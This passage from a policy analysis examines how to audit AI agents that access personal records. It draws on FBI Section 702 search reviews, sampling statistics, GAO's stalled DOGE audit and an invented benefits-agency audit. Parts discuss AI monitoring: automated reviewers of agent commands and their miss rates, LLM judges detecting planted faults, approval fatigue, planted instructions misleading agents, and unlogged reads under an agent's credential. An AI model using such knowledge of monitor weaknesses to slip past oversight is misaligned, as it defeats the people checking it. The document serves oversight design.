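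Justice Department lawyers receive the FBI's search logs each week. They have 180 days from each search to review it, and they email the employee who ran the search if the log is unclear. They report violations to the surveillance court and to Congress. The FBI's internal auditors check the same searches separately.

The FBI introduced escalating penalties for negligent searches in June 2023. They depend on how many incidents an employee has had in the past 24 months:

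1. After one incident, the employee loses access to the data until they complete new training and a session with a lawyer.
2. After two, the employee must also sit in on a Justice Department review, and a lawyer must approve all their searches for between two weeks and a year.
3. After three, the employee loses access while a senior official decides whether to restore it.

The FBI refers suspected reckless or deliberate misconduct to its inspection division. Since July 2024, people who approve improper searches can also face consequences.

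By November 2024, the FBI had decided more than 800 cases under these rules. It found six employees negligent and referred one other for investigation. Most of the rest had made mistakes such as typing errors. So few findings of negligence could mean that staff were careful or that the officials judging them were lenient, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. The government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) states that anyone involved in a violation immediately loses access pending review, but the inspector general had found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it.

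### What the first year of reviews found

Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches from the year after April 20, 2024, and found that 127 (1.4%) broke the rules. Of those, 68 failed the legal standard for a search, mostly because of typing errors or omitted limits, but in 18 the user did not have enough facts to justify the search. Another 49 met the standard but lacked a lawyer's approval, 23 of them in the first two months of the new rule. By March 2026, the government was reporting 98.9% compliance.

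Approval also failed in less obvious ways. One employee wrote on the form that seven searches concerned the media, so the deputy director had to approve them. The lawyer who received the form approved the searches without reminding the employee of this requirement, and the employee ran them.

The inspector general relied on the Justice Department lawyers' decisions about which searches broke the rules and did not check individual searches. Those lawyers are independent of the FBI and have reported many of its violations. But they also train FBI staff, advise them on planned searches and represent the government before the surveillance court. In 2018, that court found that the lawyers and the FBI understood the legal standard differently. The 98.6% compliance rate therefore measures how often the department's lawyers accepted the FBI's searches, and no outsider has tested it.

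The full review also misses searches for Americans that users label as foreign, which was the usual mistake among the more than 60,000 mislabeled searches of 2021. To look for such errors after the 2024 law, the department's lawyers examined 498 randomly chosen searches from across the FBI that users had labeled as foreign, and found two for Americans. They found another 64 among 10,667 searches from 18 field offices and one headquarters division. At that rate, the full review would miss about 60 searches for Americans in every 10,000 labeled foreign. None of these figures includes searches made with the unlogged participants filter.

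The housing office would have a similar gap if its auditors reviewed only the accesses that the agent marked as sensitive. The software should instead mark accesses based on the records, such as a list of protected addresses, and auditors should regularly sample unmarked accesses.

### Audit fatigue and the case for judges

Some of the witnesses who thought oversight was deterring FBI searches blamed "audit fatigue" from answering to more than one set of reviewers. Several feared the FBI could miss a threat as a result. The evidence is secondhand, since nobody who ran searches told the inspector general that they were personally reluctant. One field office requires a written reason and a lawyer's approval even for searches about foreigners. Staff there said they appreciated the "top cover" this gave them.

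The inspector general recommended that the FBI's internal auditors do less duplicate work while the Justice Department was still reviewing every search labeled as involving an American. The 2024 law's requirement for those reviews was due to end by April 20, 2026, but the FBI said in its response that it would keep working with the department to review all such searches.

Writers from the Brennan Center argue instead, in Just Security, that courts should approve the searches, which would make many of the internal checks unnecessary. An FBI agent with a weak case would risk only a judge's refusal, so fear of discipline would no longer discourage good searches. They also argue that a warrant rule is now practical because searches have fallen. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether the American had been in contact with a target, which by the government's figures would remove 62–98%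 of applications. At the 7,413 searches reported for 2025, that would leave about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. A warrant amendment fell one vote short in the House in 2024, and the civil society groups that wrote to Congress in November 2026 asked for one again, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

A judge could refuse searches like the 18 that lacked enough facts. But most of the other failures came after approval, when the user mistyped a term or left out a limit. A court order would not prevent those mistakes, so someone would still have to compare each search with what the judge allowed.

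### From 9,089 searches to 200,000 a day

Suppose a state gives housing agents to all its counties, and together the agents access records 200,000 times a day. They would pass the FBI's yearly total in just over an hour. At the FBI's violation rate of 1.4%, about 2,800 of each day's accesses would be violations. If a person took five minutes to review each access, reviewing one day's log would take more than 16,000 hours, or a full working day for about 2,080 people.

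The FBI's rate is only a starting point, because agents make different mistakes than people do. An agent is less likely to mistype a name, but a badly written rule can make it repeat the same violation thousands of times. All 2,800 violations might then have one cause, and reviewers would need to find only one of them to stop the rest.

Asking people to approve each access in advance works no better at this scale. By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. The company's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that users accepted 97% of these requests and said that automated review would replace most of them.

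According to Anthropic figures in a post by Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, and programmers approving their own agent's commands may be less careful than a lawyer reviewing a colleague's search. Still, the drop within a session suggests that any supervisor who has to approve a long queue of requests may miss more problems as the queue goes on.

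### What a random sample can show

Auditors can learn much about a day's log from a few hundred accesses if they choose them at random. As in the deletion test, the chance that *n* sampled accesses include at least one violation is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*, where *p* is the share of accesses that break the rules.

| Violations among 200,000 accesses | Rate | Chance that 300 sampled accesses include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
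|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 1.4% | 98.5% | About 210 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.5% | About 52,000 |

The formula assumes the sample is a small part of the log, so the last figure in the table includes a correction. Finding common faults takes far fewer checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether people understand research that AI has done for them. It calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the audited work would fail.

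A log can contain violations even if a sample of it has none. Auditors can calculate the highest violation rate, *p*, that would still give a clean sample of *n* accesses 5% of the time by solving *(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large samples the answer is close to *3/n*. If all 300 sampled accesses are clean, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%, which at 200,000 accesses a day could still mean as many as 2,000 violations a day.

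Even when a small sample contains violations, it gives only a rough estimate of the violation rate. Justice Department lawyers found four violations of any kind in their random sample of 498 searches labeled foreign, a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2%.

These calculations also assume that violations are independent of one another, which they often are not. Among the searches labeled foreign, a single FBI employee who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 labeling errors. An agent's violations may cluster even more, because every access in a run follows the same instruction and uses the same software. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

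*effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Here *m* is the number of accesses taken from each run, and *ρ* measures how similar accesses within a run are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If auditors take 100 accesses from each of three runs and *ρ* is 0.5, they learn about as much as they would from six independent accesses. Taking one access from each of 300 runs would be better.

### When to add risk-based selection

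The rarest violations may be the most serious. If ten of the 200,000 accesses are investigators looking up former partners, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly miss them all. Auditors should add risk-based selection whenever they can describe a violation that is too serious to miss and too rare for a random sample to find. For the housing agents, software could select:

- every access to a protected address
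- every read that appears only in the data-store log
- repeated lookups of one person in unrelated tasks
- lookups of anyone who shares a surname, address or phone number with the investigator
- requests that the software refused and then allowed in a different form

Suppose these rules select 400 accesses a day, including eight of the ten lookups of former partners. Reviewers could check all 400 in about 33 hours. A random sample of the same size would probably contain none of the ten.

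The software picks accesses that look suspicious, so its selections cannot show how common violations are overall. Auditors also need a random sample to estimate that rate and to find violations that nobody thought to write a rule for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* likewise recommends choosing some audits at random, or taking a set share from each part of the organisation, so that auditors can follow trends. Sampling each county separately would also stop the largest one from filling the sample.

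The Justice Department combines these methods for the FBI. It reviews every batch job and every politically sensitive search, and samples the searches labeled foreign.

### Using a model to review the log

A language model could read all 200,000 accesses, and some auditors already use one for related work. The inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other inspection data (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). How well a model reviews an agent depends heavily on what information it has and what it has to check.

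*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested whether language models could detect faults in an AI agent's runs on a simulated customer service desk. Mohammadi planted one fault at a time in otherwise correct runs, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A small language model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. But it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It still missed most of the false promises planted in replies. An even smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct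 run.

A reviewer that sees only the housing agent's final list of 30 households therefore could not detect an improper wage lookup. It needs the log of the whole run.

A model may also flag a problem that nobody acts on. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the company's automatic quality check failed none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the model behind the check recorded a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes were about the customer's cart or order confirmation. But the model could score conversations only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, and the quality check did not use those scores. The housing office should give its reviewer a category for each rule in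 the purpose statement and name the person who must act on each flag.

Tests of models that look for privacy violations have produced very different results:

- In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of office agents, a model agreed with people 88% of the time about whether an agent had used particular information. In 38 of the 43 disagreements, the model missed a use that people had seen.
- *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) examined 120 decisions by the model judge supplied with PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark. The judge agreed with each of two human readers about 75% of the time, while the readers agreed with each other 96% of the time.
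- In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a model agreed with people on 92% of 50 tasks. The researchers attribute this largely to clear written privacy rules and to the judge's use of the leaked text in the agent's record.

The last result supports writing a precise purpose statement, since a model can apply one more reliably than a vague idea of privacy. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) also found that models judged a case more consistently when they were first given several people's judgments of it. Models still have difficulty with long logs. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), they agreed well with people on simple checks of a programming agent, such as which files it had read, but struggled when they had to follow all its actions from start to finish.

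A model's rate of agreement with human reviewers can also be misleading. If 1.4% of accesses break the rules, a model that approves everything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 98.6% of the time. The office needs to know what share of violations the model catches and how often it flags a proper access.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, on Anthropic's benchmarks, the company's automated reviewer of programming commands missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. If a reviewer of the housing agents did as well, it would catch 2,324 of the day's 2,800 violations and wrongly flag about 790 proper accesses. People could check all the flags in about 260 hours instead of 16,000, but they would not see the other 476 violations.

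The office can correct its violation rate for these errors with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

*true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

In this example, the reviewer flags about 1.56% of accesses, and the formula gives (1.56 − 0.4) / (83 − 0.4), or 1.4%. The formula gives the number of missed violations but doesn't identify them. It also fails if the reviewer flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out about the coffee brand's quality check.

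Model reviewers may also be biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which model judges favored answers from models similar to themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes judges that favored an answer because of where it appeared in a list. Most of this research concerns the quality of answers, so it does not establish that a model overlooks violations by a similar agent. Using a reviewer model from a different company is still an easy precaution. It may also help against planted instructions, since text in a claimant's file that misled the agent could also mislead a similar model reading the log.

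Before relying on a model to review logs, auditors should copy some real runs, plant a violation in each copy and check that the model flags the copies but not the originals. They should repeat this test whenever the model or the agent changes. People should also review a random sample of the accesses that the model cleared, since its mistakes there would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Too few people

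Agencies may adopt agents because they lack the staff to check them. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, said the government no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring instead. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favored human involvement and argued by analogy that people who give a gun to a child remain responsible for the consequences.

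The FBI unit that audited searches had only three employees and three contractors, and more than a dozen vacancies, even before the bureau downgraded the unit's parent office. Companies have similar gaps in oversight. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature system for governing them.

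An office can work out in advance what its reviewers can establish. Two people who each review 12 accesses an hour for six hours can check 144 a day. If all of them are clean, the violation rate is probably below about 2%. After 20 days without finding a violation, that limit falls to about 0.1%, provided nobody has changed the agent or its rules. At 200,000 accesses a day, that could still mean as many as 200 violations daily. If the office considers that too many, it has to hire more reviewers or give the agents less to do.

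### What replaces discipline

An investigator who uses an agent to find a former partner should face the same discipline as one who searches by hand. But when a faulty rule or a planted instruction caused the violation, there may be nobody to punish. The office then has to stop the agent, repair the damage and tell the people who were harmed.

If a faulty rule causes a violation, the office has to suspend the other agents that use the rule as well as stop the run that broke it. The log records the rule and model version behind each access, so the office can identify every agent that might repeat the violation. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, similarly includes the agent's credential in every log entry, so an operator can cancel the credential and trace what the agent did with it.

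The office should decide in advance which violations require suspension, because a team that depends on an agent will be tempted to call every violation minor. For example, the office could suspend all the agents if one opens a protected address, but stop only the task involved if an agent looks up wages for someone outside the approved list. Staff must be able to take over urgent claims during a suspension.

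Before restarting an agent, the office should test the fix on the run that failed and on others like it. If the problem returns, the office could escalate its response, as the FBI does with its penalties. After a second violation of the same kind, it could have a person approve each access in that category, and after a third, it could take the agent off the task.

**Rollback.** If an agent has changed records, the office needs to restore the earlier values. *OpenPort Protocol* gives each proposed change and each completed change its own number, which helps staff find what to reverse. Staff should add a correction instead of erasing the agent's entry, because a colleague may already have acted on that entry. Nobody can undo a disclosure, but the office can delete its own copies and ask every recipient to do the same and confirm in writing.

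**Correcting decisions.** Suppose a faulty rule let the agents read the wages of 40 people outside the approved list, and investigators stopped six claimants' benefits partly because of what they saw. Reviewers should be able to use the log's entries on onward use to trace the 40 lookups to those six decisions. Someone who has not seen the wages should then decide the six cases again and restore any benefits that the remaining evidence does not justify stopping.

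This is harder to accept when the improper lookup revealed real fraud. The housing office could make an exception for good faith, as the trial court did in the *Hasbajrami* case. But if it keeps everything its agents find improperly, it has little reason to prevent violations.

The FBI must promptly tell members of Congress when it searches for their names in Section 702 data, unless its director decides that doing so would impede an investigation. The law has no similar rule for other Americans, even when a search was improper. The housing office should write to anyone whose records an investigator improperly received or whose benefits were affected by improper access. The letter should explain which records the agent read, who saw them, what the office decided as a result and how to challenge the decision. If a claimant has fled her home, the office must not send a letter about her to the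 address she left.

Many agent logs would not contain enough information to write such a letter. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) examined agents in finance, where lenders must be able to give people the main reasons for an adverse credit decision. No agent framework in the deployment it describes could produce a suitable record of each decision by itself, so developers had to add logging of the messages between agents. The housing office can test its own logs before its agents start work by stopping a fictional claimant's benefit and asking someone outside the team to write the letter from the log alone.

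## Keeping outside auditors able to check

A complete log is little use to an outside auditor who cannot obtain it. GAO spent 18 months asking six federal agencies what their Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) teams could access, and reported in September 2026 that it could not determine this.

### Six agencies, 18 months

The executive order that created DOGE in January 2025 required agency heads to give its central office "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and IT systems. Agencies also set up their own DOGE teams. Democrats in Congress, including the ranking members (senior minority-party members) of several committees, requested an examination of those teams, as Bracken (2026) reported in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*.

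According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), four of the six agencies said their teams had access to more than 23 systems, and the other two did not name any. The systems managed contracts, grants, staff and finances, and contained personal data. GAO could not establish what the teams were allowed to do in them, such as whether they could view personal data or change records.

| Agency | What GAO received | What GAO could not establish |
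|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Confirmation of access to eight systems; proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training | Whether the rest of the team had the training |
| Department of Education | Confirmation that two of six team members had access; security rules signed by five | The level of access; whether the sixth person signed |
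| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Proof that two team members took security training; a background check in progress for one and a 2017 check for the other | Whether the 2017 check had a favorable result |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information about systems | Whether it applied its security controls |
| Small Business Administration | Nothing about systems or controls | Everything it asked about |
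| Department of Veterans Affairs | Nothing about systems or controls | Everything it asked about |

GAO did not report any misuse of data at these agencies, but it lacked the records that could have revealed misuse. Most of these records were routine, such as a list of permissions or a signed form, and an agency that has them can usually find them quickly. Outsiders cannot tell whether the missing records never existed or the agencies chose not to share them.

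The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, let GAO see its sign-in logs. GAO found that no DOGE team member's account had signed in between April 16 and July 25, 2025. But a member of the board's IT staff had alleged improper access by DOGE staff who arrived in March, before the period GAO checked. The board's inspector general was investigating that allegation separately.

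### The agencies' objections

Two of the six agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). NOAA's general counsel did not believe GAO had the "necessary statutory authority" to audit at a ranking member's request. The SEC's lawyers thought only a committee or its chair could request an audit, according to *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog post openly scornful of the agencies.

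The objection has some basis in the text of the law, which requires GAO to evaluate a program when a committee with jurisdiction asks, and a ranking member is not a committee. But the same law lets GAO start an evaluation on its own initiative, so the requester's identity should not decide whether an agency has to answer. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reported that GAO's general counsel has told GAO staff that other agencies use the same argument.

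The CFPB, the SEC and the Education Department cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Education Department wanted a guarantee that GAO would keep DOGE employees' personal details confidential. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained such information from these agencies and protects it as strictly as the agency's own head must. In an earlier dispute with the CFPB, GAO had rejected the idea that litigation limits its right to records (Consumer Finance Monitor, *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts*, 2026). A lawsuit is a poor reason to withhold the sixth signature on a standard form, though it is a reason for lawyers to check what an agency hands over.

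The CFPB objected most strongly, telling GAO that the requests imposed "an undue burden on its operations" and revealed a "fundamental lack of understanding" of how the government manages personnel. According to Bureaucracy Times, the bureau's lawyers also called the audit a "fishing expedition" and accused GAO of harassing the bureau on behalf of a few members of Congress. Audits take staff time, and an auditor can ask for too much, but the bureau's own policy requires training before anyone uses its data, so it should already have had the training records.

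The Small Business Administration gave no reason for not responding. In June 2026, after more than a year of requests, the Department of Veterans Affairs confirmed that it would not answer or explain why.

GAO met similar resistance at the White House. GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026) identified 206 DOGE personnel who had held positions in the Executive Office of the President. NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* reports that the White House told GAO that DOGE employees had received ethics training, but the White House did not supply records to prove it.

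GAO can sue an agency for records, but only after a formal demand and two 20-day waiting periods. The president or the White House budget director can block some suits by certifying that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work. GAO sued in 2002 for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case. Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue in 2017, but an agency that refuses to hand over records still faces no automatic penalty.

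### The surveillance court's withheld opinion

Outsiders also cannot read the March 17, 2026 ruling in which the surveillance court approved another year of Section 702 collection and reportedly objected to the agencies' filtering tools. The Director of National Intelligence has to review significant opinions and publish them within 180 days. The deadline for the March 2026 ruling passed on September 13, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). The director's office published the court's March 2025 opinion, with redactions, on September 12, 2025 (ODNI, 2025).

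Senators had asked for the new opinion much sooner. In April, the Republican chair and Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that they expected its release within 15 days, in time for the debate on renewing Section 702. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office, quotes their letter. Wyden (2026) told colleagues in June that the administration had refused. He described the court's findings in a classified letter, which senators and cleared staff could read at a secure office in the Capitol complex but could not discuss in public.

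The administration has not publicly argued that the opinion must stay secret. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, reports that Todd Blanche, the Attorney General, answered "Yes" in July when asked in writing whether he would declassify it by the deadline. Before his confirmation as Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton said the government was "working arduously to expeditiously declassify" it. Senator Alex Padilla has said that the Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling. An appeal might make officials reluctant to publish, but the law lets them redact sensitive passages or, if that is still too risky, publish a summary.

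Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the delay in releasing the court's opinion is illegal. EPIC requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October, received no response and sued on November 24. Rijo (2026) noted in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that the opinion was by then 72 days overdue.

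Lawsuits like this can work, but slowly and only in part. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered the FBI to give the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, records of Section 702 violations. The FBI finished its review within five days but took another three weeks to hand over the records, and it withheld 14 pages completely, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

The secrecy also affects people outside intelligence work. Anyone who builds a search tool for AI agents has to decide when narrowing a set of results counts as a new search of someone's records. A federal judge has apparently just ruled on that question for a very large store of joined data, but the tool's designers cannot read the ruling.

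### Overseers who can lose their posts

An auditor can also miss a record because an agency denies having it. Before their 2012 report, Senate investigators asked DHS for an assessment of fusion centers. The department first denied that the assessment existed, then produced it. The investigators got it because they already knew what to ask for. They also found that DHS officials had claimed some fusion centers existed when they did not.

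The FBI set up its Office of Internal Auditing in 2020, after the Justice Department's inspector general found serious errors in applications to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser. In May 2025, the bureau closed the office and moved its work into the Inspection Division. The merger may reduce duplication with the Justice Department's reviews, but auditors who report to the FBI's leaders have little protection if those leaders decide to reorganise them.

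Independent overseers were vulnerable too. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members to vote. Removals in January 2025 left it with one member, Beth Williams, a Republican. That month, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

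### Conditions to settle before the agent starts

The housing office has the least reason to refuse an auditor before the office starts relying on the agent. A year later, it may have a backlog that only the agent can clear, or a mistake it would rather keep quiet. The county should therefore approve the agent only if six conditions are met.

The first is a copy of the log kept outside the office. The wage agency could store it without being able to read it, because the entries are encrypted and the state auditor would hold the master key. The copy should also include the permissions in force, training records and signed security rules, because GAO mostly failed to get those. A numbered list of every internal review of the agent would make it harder to deny that a review exists.

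The approval also has to name the auditor and the law that entitles that auditor to the records. A general promise to cooperate with oversight would leave the office free to argue about who may ask. The approval should let the auditor start a review without a request from anyone, rule out pending litigation as a reason to refuse, and name a substitute in case the auditor's post is vacant. California's state auditor law is a useful model because it gives the auditor access to the records of state and local bodies and makes refusing that access a misdemeanor.

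Suppliers will hold some of the evidence. The company that provides the model knows which version answered each request, and the owner of the data platform may hold the permission settings and the data-store log. Their contracts should let the auditor obtain these records directly, without the county's consent, and require suppliers to keep old model versions available for replay tests. These terms should also bind subcontractors and stay in force for some years after the contract ends. The GDPR already requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to accept audits by that customer or an auditor the customer appoints, but this doesn't help an auditor the customer wants to keep out.

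The fourth condition is a deadline for answering. In an earlier audit, GAO sent the CFPB questions on May 28, 2025 and asked for answers by June 6. The bureau requested and received several extensions but still did not answer as agreed. The housing office could have ten working days to respond, with a single extension of ten more. Each request should also stop the office from deleting relevant logs. If the office deletes its logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the EU's AI Act, most of the evidence would be gone before a dispute as long as GAO's ended.

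Every quarter, the office should publish how many people's records its agents accessed, the total number of accesses, the number of confirmed violations and how long it took to answer each of the auditor's requests. It can leave out a figure that might identify someone, such as a single protected address in a small town. The auditor should publish findings separately, because an operator's own figures can omit important context. VPNLab.io points out that the intelligence agencies' March 2026 fact sheets gave the FBI's high compliance rate without mentioning the surveillance court's objections. The office could have 30 days to request redactions, after which the auditor may publish even if the office has not responded. The surveillance court's opinion, by contrast, stays secret until officials act.

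Finally, the agent should stop if the office refuses the auditor access. Software can enforce this if the agent's permission to obtain new credentials expires every month and the auditor must sign the renewal. Suspension matters more for agents than it did for DOGE teams because agents work faster. At 200,000 accesses a day, a state's housing agents would access records about 110 million times in the 18 months that GAO spent on its audit. To prevent abuse, the auditor should be able to withhold a renewal only because records are missing, and the office should be able to challenge the decision before a judge within days.

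### The case against wide access

An intelligence agency has reason to keep its logs secret, because they show which foreigners the government is watching and a leak could warn them. Congress accepted part of this argument when it barred GAO from suing for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. But secrecy is a better reason to restrict who may read the logs than to bar all outsiders, and judges and inspectors general already handle such material. A housing office has much less to keep secret, so ordinary confidentiality rules should be enough for its auditor.

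**Security.** A second copy of the log gives hackers a second target, and the 2026 break-in at the Homeland Security network shows that government systems are not safe places to amass sensitive files. Encryption reduces the damage from a stolen copy, but it gives hackers a strong reason to steal the auditor's master key, so the auditor should keep that key offline.

The CFPB's complaint about burden would be more convincing from a small county with no spare staff. But an auditor who already has a copy of the log can answer many questions without contacting the office. The auditor's own staff are the main expense, so counties may need to share them.

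Trump administration officials have also accused GAO of partisan influence, and the White House budget office considered some of its requests "invasive", according to the Daily Herald. Auditors who choose their targets will face this suspicion, fairly or not. A fixed schedule would help, because an auditor who samples every county's log each quarter doesn't have to decide which offices deserve attention.

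**Separation of powers.** The executive branch carries out the law, and it can object when an arm of Congress interferes. The objection is weak against an auditor who only reads records, since Congress cannot legislate sensibly about programs it cannot examine. It is much stronger against an auditor who can suspend an AI agent. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not let the head of GAO decide federal budget cuts, because Congress can remove that official and may not control how the executive carries out the law. A law that let GAO switch off a federal agency's AI agents would probably fail for the same reason. Congress could instead forbid agencies to spend money on an agent while they withhold its logs, or let a judge order the suspension. A county would have to check its state's constitution, since states divide these powers differently.

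### What a company can promise and what needs a law

A private company could adopt a version of all six conditions immediately. Suppose a bank runs an agent on its customer, complaint and personnel records. It can promise its customers in writing that it will have an outside audit, and they can sue if it breaks the promise. But the bank picks and pays the auditor, and can rewrite the terms when the contract comes up for renewal.

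| Condition | What a company can do alone | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside copy of the log | Pay another firm to hold an encrypted copy | Making unwilling companies keep one |
| Named auditor | Appoint a firm for a fixed term | Access for an auditor the company did not choose, with penalties for refusal |
| Supplier contracts | Negotiate audit terms, if it is a large enough customer | Minimum terms that small customers also receive |
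| Deadlines | Put them in its contracts | Enforcement on behalf of people who have no contract, such as job applicants |
| Published counts | Publish its own figures | Common definitions, so that people can compare companies |
| Suspension | Let the auditor refuse to renew the agent's credentials | A suspension that managers cannot reverse |

A housing claimant needs an auditor with legal powers more than a bank customer does, because she cannot take her claim to another county, while a customer who distrusts the bank's answers can move their money. The county board could impose most of the conditions on its housing office by ordinance. It would probably need state legislation to bind suppliers that refuse the contract terms, or to stop a later board from repealing the ordinance soon after an auditor asks for the log.

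## A worked audit of one agent on benefit, wage and address records

This case and its numbers are invented. A state benefits agency uses an agent to look for possible overpayments in joined benefit, wage and address records. The agent only flags cases, and a caseworker decides whether to ask for money back. In one month the agent completes 10,000 runs, and its log lists 400,000 reads, an average of 40 per run. The state auditor examines that month.

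The agency's purpose statement allows three tasks: comparing a claimant's declared income with wages that employers reported, checking whether a change of address affects a claim, and preparing a flagged case for a caseworker. It lists 18 data fields and names the agency's overpayment unit as the only recipient.

### How the auditor grades evidence

The auditor follows GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, which applies to performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025. Its evidence rules, set out in GAO's *Requirements*, require enough evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. The evidence must also be relevant, valid and reliable, and a large volume does not make up for lacking those qualities. Even an agent log with 400,000 entries is therefore weak evidence of the agent's reach until the auditor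 knows what the log omits.

The standards also describe which kinds of evidence are generally more reliable:

| More reliable | Less reliable | Example from this audit |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own test or observation | Evidence obtained indirectly | Trying to open a field, instead of reading a list of permissions |
| Original documents | Copies | The log itself, instead of a spreadsheet made from it |
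| A knowledgeable, unbiased third party | Managers of the audited body | The data owner's log, instead of the agent team's summary |
| People who can speak freely | People who may feel intimidated | Interviewing a technician without a manager in the room |

GAO warns that these comparisons cannot settle the matter alone. For example, the data owner's log could have faults too.

The auditor starts with the purpose statement because it supplies the rule for judging the agent in every later step. The auditor has to reconcile the logs before sampling them, since a random sample of an incomplete log cannot include the missing entries. The deletion test comes last because the other steps may reveal unlisted copies.

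### Step 1: Compare the tasks with the purpose statement

The software labels every run "overpayment review" because the agency has approved only one purpose statement. An auditor who counted the labels would find 10,000 compliant runs, even if some had another purpose.

This auditor sorts the runs by what caseworkers asked the agent to do. A language model groups them first, and people then read examples from each group. Three groups match the permitted tasks. The fourth contains instructions such as "find current addresses for the people on this list". The lists came from the state revenue department, which wanted to find people who owed tax.

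A word search of all the instructions finds 61 of these runs, and their final outputs give the department the addresses of 340 people. The purpose statement allows neither the task nor the recipient. In separate interviews, caseworkers explain that a revenue official began emailing them lists after a joint meeting, and that they considered looking up the addresses routine help. The emails support their account.

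The benefits agency's lawyers reply that another law entitles the revenue department to the addresses. They may be right, but the purpose statement still forbids the use. The auditor reports a breach of the statement and leaves open whether the use was legal. GAO's *Report Content* notes that a court may have to decide whether an act broke the law.

GAO also allows interim reports on significant matters, so officials can act before the final report. The auditor writes to the agency that week. Managers tell staff to stop accepting the lists, but the software would still carry out such a request.

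### Step 2: Reconcile the two logs

The data-store log lists 412,000 reads, and the agent log lists 400,000. The auditor checks both logs for tampering, then matches them by request number. Every entry in the agent log has a matching read in the data-store log, but 12,000 reads, 2.9% of the data-store total, appear only in the data-store log.

These reads are a small share of the total, but they don't look like retries after dropped connections. A retry would have a request number, and these reads have none. They also come in groups of three, mostly at night, with each group covering the benefit, wage and address records of one household.

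A technician recognises the pattern. To speed up later runs, a program gathers each household's records, has a language model summarise them, and caches the result. During the month it summarised 4,000 households, which took 12,000 reads. The program uses the agent's credential, but its designers thought of it as a performance improvement. Nobody had classed its work as access, so the agent's logging software did not record it.

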